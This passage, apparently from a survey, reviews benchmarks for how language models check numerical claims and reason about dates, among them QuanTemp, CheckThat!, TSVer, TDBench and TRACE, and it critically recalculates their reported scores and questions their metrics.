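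The same reviewer also rejected a claim that a company had increased a credit facility to $750 million. The evidence gave $460 million already drawn and $269.2 million still available:

460 + 269.2 = 729.2

The claimed figure is too high by $20.8 million, or about 3%. The agents differed only on whether that is close enough, and an auditor might well agree with GPT-20B.

Saha and colleagues do not count how many errors came from comparative words. They also looked only at claims that the GPT-20B version of the system got wrong and another version got right, so their examples leave out cases where strictness helped. A fairer test would rewrite each claim to spell out the comparison, for example "X scored higher than Y on every test". If a verifier still gave the wrong verdict, it would have misread or miscalculated the numbers. QuanTemp's comparison scores combine these errors with errors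 in interpreting comparative words.

### The 2025 CheckThat! contest

CheckThat! is an annual contest in automated fact-checking. Its 2025 edition included a task on numerical claims in English, Spanish and Arabic, based on QuanTemp and new claims. *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 3 on Fact-Checking Numerical Claims* (V, Setty and colleagues, 2025) reports 258 valid entries from 13 teams. A team called LIS won in all three languages. The last column shows the score for answering "false" every time, calculated from the label counts.

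| Language | Test claims | Labels | LIS | Second place | Always "false" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3,656 | 3 | 59.5 | 55.7 | 25.6 |
| Spanish | 1,806 | 3 | 50.3 | 36.0 | 30.7 |
| Arabic | 482 | 2 | 96.2 | 63.5 | 36.4 |

LIS was the only team to beat the best English result from 2024, but not by a statistically significant margin. Its system used one language model to write questions about each claim, another to search for evidence, and a third, trained on the contest's claims, to give the verdict.

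The lowest English score in the contest, 25.57, is what a system would get by labeling every claim false. In Spanish, that strategy would be right on 85% of the claims, but the third-placed team's macro F1 was 24.4, well below what the strategy would score. Macro F1 gives each of the three classes equal weight, so true and conflicting claims determine two thirds of the Spanish score even though they make up only 15% of the claims.

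The Arabic result is harder to explain. The Arabic claims have no "conflicting" label, which makes the task easier, but the second-placed team had the same advantage and scored 33 points lower. V and colleagues partly credit LIS's search and training. The Arabic set also contains few comparisons: they made up 2.6% of a sample of 776 training claims, against about 10% in English and Spanish. The ranking gives each team one score per language, so it does not show whether LIS had become better at comparisons or at any other type of claim.

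### Choosing among several reasoning traces

A language model may reach different verdicts when it judges the same claim several times. Chungkham, V and colleagues (2025), in *Think Right, Not More*, used this to improve results on QuanTemp. Their method has three steps:

1. Llama 3.1 8B or GPT-4o-mini writes up to ten reasoning traces for a claim, each with a verdict.
2. A smaller model scores each trace by how likely it is to lead to the right verdict.
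3. The system adopts the verdict of the trace with the highest score.

The researchers trained the scoring model on traces for claims with known verdicts. They used traces that reached the right verdict as good examples and the others as bad ones. Choosing the trace with the highest score worked better than taking a majority vote.

Some claims may not need several traces, so a second version first estimates whether a claim is complex and writes only one trace if it is not. This version scored 18.8% higher on QuanTemp than writing one trace for every claim, and it was 1.8 times as efficient as writing several for every claim. The 18.8% is probably a relative gain, like the percentages in the original QuanTemp paper, which would mean a score of 50 rising to about 59.

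Chungkham and colleagues attribute the gain to fewer cases of what they call reasoning drift, in which a model starts out correctly and then talks itself out of the right answer. They found this problem in about 34% of QuanTemp claims. One claim says that Kenyans abroad sent home more than 400 billion shillings in 2021. One snippet gives the same figure, and another gives $3,718 million. The two agree if a dollar was worth slightly more than 107.6 shillings:

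400,000 million / 3,718 million = 107.6

The model treated the two amounts as a contradiction and answered "conflicting". The trace that the scoring model selected reached the right verdict, "true", but the published extract mentions only minor variations in wording and units and contains no conversion. Choosing better traces can therefore raise a score without improving the arithmetic, and it cannot help when every trace is wrong.

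The 2026 CheckThat! contest turned this method into a task, which Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues (2026) describe in *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab*. The organisers had GPT-4o-mini write 20 traces for each training claim. Teams had to build a system that ranks the traces and derives a verdict from the best ones. The final score combines macro F1 on the verdicts with Recall@5, the share of a claim's correct traces that the system places in its top five.

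Sinha and Shrestha (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026*, report their results separately for each verdict. Their main English system used a language model to score the traces. A simpler system used word frequencies and checked whether the same numbers appeared in the claim, the evidence and the trace. The table compares both systems with the best model from 2024.

| System | True | False | Conflicting | Macro F1 |
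|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best QuanTemp model, 2024 | 49.7 | 77.9 | 47.3 | 58.3 |
| Main English system, 2026 | 72.4 | 88.8 | 12.7 | 58.0 |
| Simpler English system, 2026 | 70.4 | 87.9 | 18.0 | 58.8 |
| Arabic system, 2026 | 82.2 | 87.5 | – | 84.9 |

(The paper gives the main system's macro F1 as 58.98, but its three scores average 57.98.)

The three English systems have almost the same overall score, a macro F1 of about 58, which hides large differences between labels. The 2026 systems scored more than 20 points higher on true claims and about 30 points lower on conflicting ones. This doesn't show that systems got worse at recognising half-truths, because the test sets differ and a system usually scores lower on a rare label.

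The "conflicting" label also accounts for most of the difference between languages. The main English system averages 80.6 over true and false claims alone, only about 4 points below the Arabic score.

Recall@5 is hard to interpret. If 15 of a claim's 20 traces are correct, even a perfect ranking scores only 5/15, or 33%. A random ranking would score 5/20, or 25%, on average. Sinha and Shrestha report 24.8% for their main English system, so its ranking may have been no better than chance. The comparison is rough because some claims have fewer than 20 traces after the organisers remove duplicates, and others may have no correct trace.

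Missing evidence affects this contest too. CheckThat! Lab's *Task 2* (2026), the official task page, includes a sample claim about a photograph from an allegedly hacked account. Its only number is a count of the people in the picture. The traces contain repeated remarks that the evidence does not mention any such photograph. Since the task has no label for missing evidence, nine of the 15 verdicts are "false" and six are "conflicting". The fact-checkers labelled the claim "conflicting", but a system that gets it wrong has not made a numerical error.

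### Claims about time series

*TSVer* (Strong and Vlachos, 2025) uses claims that require much more work with numbers. It pairs 304 claims from 41 fact-checking organisations with 400 time series, which are records of a quantity such as population or emissions over many years. Strong and Vlachos avoided claims that a simple look-up or sum could settle. A system has to choose the relevant series, countries and years, compare the figures, and give a verdict with a written justification.

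The choice of years can change the verdict. Annotators checked a 2021 claim by Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, against figures for emissions and economic growth from 1990 to 2020. Gemini 2.5 Pro used the years 1990 to 2019 and found support for the claim. Leaving out 2020 excluded the effect of the pandemic, which was the fact-checkers' main objection.

The table shows results on the 280 test claims. The justification score measures how well the individual facts in the model's text agree with those in the annotators' text. The evidence score measures whether the model chose the same series and years as the annotators.

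| Model | Correct verdicts | Macro F1 | Justification | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.6% | 54.1 | 47.4 | 27.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 62.9% | 52.6 | 46.5 | 25.8 |
| Mistral Large | 62.1% | 48.1 | 40.9 | 20.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55.4% | 39.6 | 44.0 | 15.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.2% | 24.5 | 25.1 | 3.2 |

The first three models are within four correct verdicts of each other, but Mistral Large is about 6 points behind Gemini on both macro F1 and justifications. Llama 3.3 70B scored higher than Mistral Large on justifications, although it got 19 more verdicts wrong. About 54% of the claims are labelled "refuted", so Llama's 55.4% accuracy is hardly better than giving that answer every time. All five models are now well behind the best current models.

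A model can reason well and still get a low justification score if it supports the right verdict with different facts from the ones the annotators chose. The scoring may also favour some models, because Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is closely related to the leading model, compared the models' justifications with the annotators', and GPT-4o had suggested statements for the annotators to use.

The evidence score has the opposite weakness, since it can miss a serious error. For each series that the model chose correctly, it divides the number of years in both ranges by the number of years in either. In the Johnson example that gives:

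30 / 31 = 97%

The one missing year costs 3% of this part of the score, although it changes the verdict.

As with QuanTemp, the verdict scores measure searching and reasoning together. Llama 3.1 8B failed on 42.5% of the claims because it had selected more data than it could process at once, so it never compared any figures for them. Strong and Vlachos did not test the models by giving them the correct data. Their annotations record the right series and years for every claim, so another researcher could give these to each model and measure its reasoning separately.

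## Generated tests of dates and durations

TSVer's verdicts depend on both finding the right figures and reasoning about them. A test generated by a program can measure the two abilities separately, because the program has the correct answer and every date it depends on.

Dates and durations suit generated tests well because the calendar follows fixed rules and two periods can relate to each other in only 13 ways. For example, one may end before the other begins, overlap it or fall inside it. A program can therefore write thousands of questions with known answers and vary one source of difficulty at a time, such as the relation between the periods, the number of events or the way a date is written.

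### Questions from a database

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs*, present TDBench, a test built from tables in which every row has a start date and an end date. It creates a question in three steps:

1. A rule of the table states that a country has at most one president at a time, so a country, an office and a date together determine a name.
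2. A program writes a database query with a condition about time, such as a term as president of Brazil that ended exactly four months before 1 May 2019.
3. GPT-4o turns the query into an English question, and the database returns the answer, Michel Temer, along with the date on which his term ended, 1 January 2019.

The researchers checked 130 of the English questions and found that 91.5% matched the query. When a new president takes office, someone only has to update the table for the program to produce new questions and answers.

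The method can also produce questions that have no answer, such as which US president's term ended exactly half a year before 20 January 2001. A model answered Bill Clinton, whose term ended on 20 January itself, so it had probably just matched the date. Even with the relevant table rows in the prompt, GPT-4o handled only 62.4% of such questions correctly, and Mixtral 8x7B, a smaller open model, handled 7.8%.

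### Right answers with wrong dates

TDBench scores both a model's answer and the dates in its explanation. In one part, models answered questions about the present, such as who is currently king of the Netherlands, and had to say when the answer became true. The table shows the averages for eight models.

| Subject | Right answer | Right answer and right date | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia topics | 56.9% | 35.2% | 21.7 |
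| Laws on same-sex couples | 83.5% | 40.7% | 42.8 |
| Carbon taxes | 48.2% | 23.1% | 25.1 |
| UNESCO heritage | 60.7% | 28.6% | 32.1 |
| Netflix programmes | 28.6% | 22.4% | 6.2 |

On the Wikipedia topics, 38% of the right answers did not include the right date (21.7 / 56.9). Scoring the dates also changed the ranking. GPT-4o led Llama 3.1 70B by 73.9% to 64.6% on answers alone, but Llama led by 56.7% to 48.8% when the date also had to be right.

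One question is whether Cheoyongmu, a Korean court dance, is currently on UNESCO's heritage list. It has been since 2009. Seven of the eight models answered that it was listed, but only three gave the right year. The other four gave 2011, 2015, 2019 and 2022.

right answer: 7/8 = 87.5%

right answer and right date: 3/8 = 37.5%

The model that gave 2022 was Gemma 2 27B. Going by that date, it would have answered no if asked whether the dance was on the list in 2015, although UNESCO had added it in 2009.

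The gap is only a rough measure of faulty reasoning. A person can know who the king is without knowing when he took the throne, so a wrong date does not prove that the model reasoned badly. The scoring also counts a missing date as wrong. Granite 3.1 8B answered 45.1% of the carbon tax questions correctly but scored zero once dates counted, which suggests that it often left them out or gave them in an unusable form. The model that judged the dates was also wrong in about 9% of the cases the researchers checked.

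A fairer test uses questions that depend on dates and includes the relevant table rows in the prompt. On questions with a single correct answer, GPT-4o answered 67.8% correctly, but gave both the right answer and the right dates for only 43.7%. Qwen2 72B answered fewer correctly (63.4%) but got both right much more often (57.0%). The second score still counts missing dates as wrong, and the eight models tested are all old now.

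### Checking every step

A model can also start from the right facts and reason its way to a wrong answer. *A Temporal Reasoning Benchmarking Framework for LRMs* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) introduces TRACE, a program that generates problems about how invented events relate in time and checks each step of a model's derivation. For example, the model may be told that A comes after C and that B happens during C, then asked whether A comes after B. The answer is yes, because B ends before C does, and C ends before A begins.

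TRACE controls the difficulty with a formula:

difficulty = (number of events)^1.75 × mean weight of the stated relations

"After" has a weight of 1 and "during" a weight of 2, so the example scores 3^1.75 × 1.5 ≈ 10.3. That is close to 10, the target for the easiest of the test's six levels. The hardest level has a target of 185, with 16 events and about 60 stated relations. Each level has 200 questions.

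The model must write its derivation as a list of statements about pairs of events. A solver then works out which relations the facts allow for each pair and rejects any statement that does not match exactly. Zhou and colleagues report how often models gave a right answer with valid steps and how often they did so with at least one faulty step. Adding the two gives the score an ordinary test would show.

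| Model | Right answer | Right answer and valid steps | Share of right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.9% | 83.0% | 14% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.0% | 79.8% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 88.3% | 80.5% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.7% | 58.8% | 25% |
| R1-Qwen 32B | 71.4% | 45.4% | 36% |
| R1-Qwen 14B | 69.1% | 41.1% | 41% |

Claude's final answers alone don't show that it had more trouble at the harder levels. It still answered 97.5% of the questions correctly at the hardest level, but the share of all questions where it gave the right answer but made a faulty step rose from 3.5% at the easiest level to 22% at the hardest.

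The questions are yes-or-no, and TRACE can generate one for each of the 13 relations between a pair of events. Only one of those relations is correct, so a model that always answered no would score 92% if the 200 questions at each level kept that mix.

The check on the steps is also very strict. It rejects a true statement that is less precise than the facts allow, such as "A comes before B or ends just as B begins" when only the first is possible. GPT-5-mini sometimes compared the starting points of two events, which may be sound reasoning but is not a permitted kind of step. Some of the "faulty" derivations may therefore contain no mistake. The models also think before listing their steps, so the listed steps may not be the ones that produced the answer.

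Arithmetic mistakes in a model's reasoning affect the final answer more in some models than in others. *Time to Revist Exact Match* (2025) recalculated the sums in models' written reasoning about dates. Correct sums were strongly linked to a correct final answer in smaller models and in the Llama family, and the link was weakest in the Qwen family.

### Splitting dates into tokens

Some date errors could arise before a language model begins reasoning. The year 2034, for instance, may reach the model as four tokens, one for each digit. Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (March 2026) asked in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* whether these errors come from such splitting or from how the model represents time internally.

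One test started with 750 English questions about date arithmetic, time zones and the order of events, along with their translations into German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa. A program then wrote the dates in each question in four ways, for a total of 15,000 questions. Some versions use the Islamic Hijri calendar or the Chinese lunar calendar instead of the Gregorian one.

The study compares the models' accuracy with two measures. The first is a fragmentation score from 0 to 1, which measures how badly the tokens break up a date. Gemma 3 splits the numbers in the Hausa date "Oktoba 10, 2034" into single digits and the month's name into three pieces, for a score of 0.78. The second, linearity, measures how well a linear formula can recover a date from the model's internal activity. When linearity is high, the model arranges years roughly along a line, which could make it easier to add and subtract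 them.

| Language | Correlation of fragmentation with accuracy in date arithmetic | Correlation of linearity with accuracy on all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Hausa | −0.97 | 0.10 |
| Arabic | −0.89 | 0.34 |
| German | weak | 0.44 |
| Chinese | weak | 0.75 |
| English | −0.17 | 0.77 |

A regression on 285,000 answers from 19 models gave a similar result. In Arabic and Hausa, which have less training text, fragmentation predicted errors, with a coefficient of −0.126 per standard deviation. In the other three languages, fragmentation had a coefficient of only 0.009, and linearity was the better predictor, with a coefficient of 0.087.

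Fragmentation alone can't explain why Hausa scores are so low. Averaged over the date formats, every tokeniser in the study fragments Gregorian dates more in English than in Hausa. Gemma 3's average fragmentation score is 0.44 in English and 0.33 in Hausa, but the 4-billion-parameter version answers 63.7% of the English questions correctly and only 46.3% of the Hausa ones. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that models were trained on so many split English dates that they learned to reassemble them.

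The results are correlations, and two languages are too few to represent all languages with little training text. The models also had to answer without writing out their reasoning, which may have hurt some badly. Qwen3 14B averaged 16.8%, less than half the score of the much smaller Qwen3 4B. For English claims, the study gives little reason to think tokenization causes a verifier's mistakes with dates.

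### Combining several conditions

Many questions about time involve more than one condition. In *Measuring Iterative Temporal Reasoning with Time Puzzles* (Wang and Dong, 2026), released in January, models must find every date that meets a list of conditions. A puzzle of this kind might ask for a date in the year of the first Moon landing, in July, on a Sunday and after the 15th. The conditions narrow the choice step by step:

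1969: 365 dates → July: 31 → Sundays: 4 → after the 15th: 2

The answer is 20 and 27 July 1969, and a model that gives only one of them scores zero.

The test has 600 puzzles, each with one to six solutions. Wang and Dong also wrote a second version of each puzzle that states the relevant dates, such as "1969" in place of the Moon landing. The difference between a model's scores on the two versions shows how much of its difficulty comes from recalling facts.

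| Model, without tools | Original puzzles | Dates spelled out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.3% | 84.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 35.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 15.8% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 9.3% | 41.8% |

GPT-5 scored highest of the 13 models, and the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 came second with 36.7% on the original puzzles. About two thirds of GPT-5's failures disappeared when the puzzles spelled out the dates and it no longer had to recall facts. It still failed 15% of these puzzles, so it also had trouble combining the conditions.

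Web search improved scores on the original puzzles, but models nearly always scored even higher when the puzzle gave them the dates. A tool for running code, which could have listed every Sunday in a month, lowered GPT-5's score on the original puzzles, with or without web search. The tool helped GPT-4.1 when it could also search the web.

One of the researchers tried 30 puzzles with a web browser and solved about 80% of them, but with so small a sample, the true success rate could be anywhere from 63% to 90%. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models would probably score higher.

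### Answer keys that go out of date

An outdated answer key can also distort an overall score. A test from 2023 gives China as the country with the most people, so a model that answers India, which is now correct, loses a point.

Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benchmarks Age*, measured this in five popular tests. They used a language model to pick out the questions whose answers can change, then searched the web in July 2025 for the current answers. The last column of the table is the product of the two shares before it.

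| Test | Year | Questions whose answer can change | Outdated share of those | Outdated share of the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 2.2% | 37.1% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 13.8% | 63.8% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 10.2% | 24.2% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 19.6% | 36.9% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 11.2% | 28.3% | 3.2% |

The 24% to 64% shares of outdated answers apply only to questions whose answers can change. Across all questions in the tests, between about 1% and 9% of the answers are outdated. These figures may be too high, because Jiang and colleagues found that about one in ten answers from their web search was wrong.

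The figure for BoolQ is especially doubtful. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the current answer on 77.8% of the changeable BoolQ questions. If 63.8% of the answers in the key were outdated, the model must have agreed with the current answer and contradicted the key on at least this share of them:

77.8 + 63.8 − 100 = 41.6%

The paper reports only 17.1%. The two figures may come from different set-ups, or 63.8% may be the share of answers that are still current. In that case, 36.2% would be outdated, a share similar to those in the other tests.

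An outdated answer key has a modest effect on a model's overall score, but it can change a close ranking. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4o-mini was marked wrong for giving a current answer on 23.1% of the changeable questions, which lowered its overall score by 4.5 points. Llama 3 8B lost only 1.6 points this way, so the outdated key narrowed the gap between the two models by almost 3 points.

Claim verification largely avoids this problem because its labels depend on the document, not on current facts. When Jiang and colleagues added BoolQ's old passages to the prompt, models moved towards the outdated answers, as a verifier should.

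### From questions to claims

Most of these tests ask a model to produce an answer, whereas a verifier only has to accept or reject one. That makes mistakes with dates easier to hide. Take a document that says Brandt was mayor from 2009 to 2015, and a claim that Brandt was mayor for more than four years. A verifier that misreads 2009 as 2010 still reaches the right verdict:

correct dates: 2015 − 2009 = 6 years, more than 4

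misread date: 2015 − 2010 = 5 years, more than 4

The mistake would show only if the claim gave the exact figure of six years.

*Time Present and Time Past* (Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) includes a test much closer to claim verification. The paper uses 644 documents on customs rules in Bangladesh. One of its tasks has 498 statements about these rules, about half of which contain a wrong date, value or document name. The model must say whether each statement is accurate and, if not, identify the error. The table shows the results for GPT-5.2.

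| | Altered statements rejected | Accurate statements accepted | Error identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the documents | 91.8% | about 23% | 21.5% |
| With the documents | 95.3% | about 64% | 60.7% |

(The paper does not report the middle column directly. It follows from the overall accuracies of 58.6% and 80.3%, because the published percentages fit 257 altered statements and 241 accurate ones.)

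Without the documents, GPT-5.2 rejected most of the accurate statements as well as the altered ones, which made it look excellent at catching errors. With the documents, it could tell the two apart much better but still rejected about a third of the accurate statements. It also could not say what was wrong with many of the altered statements it rejected. TDBench and TRACE found the same gap between a right verdict and a right reason. The results do not separate dates from other details. The documents also mix Bangla and English, so part of the difficulty may lie in reading them.

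A good score on one test of dates and durations poorly predicts scores on other such tests. In *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time* (Abbood, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), training six small models on part of a test raised their scores on that part by 7 to 23 points. On the matching part of a second test, the average change was between −3.2 and +1.1 points. If training on date arithmetic for one test does not improve date arithmetic on another, it may not help much with verifying claims either.

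The wording of the questions also matters. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) tests models on clock and calendar rules, such as that one minute after 1:59 can be 3:00 when the clocks go forward. Small models trained on its generated questions correctly answered 75% to 87% of new generated questions, but only 37% to 45% of questions in more natural language.

In the same study, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model from 2025, scored 95.2% on the multiple-choice part of TRAM, an older collection of questions about time, and 92.9% on TimeDial, which asks models to fill in missing times in conversations. It scored only 67.0% on TRAM's short-answer questions. The strongest current models probably have little left to gain on the multiple-choice tests, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 is already close to the maximum score on TRACE's yes-or-no answers. Scores on questions about clock changes and amended rules were lower,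 but none of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show how much of that difficulty remains.
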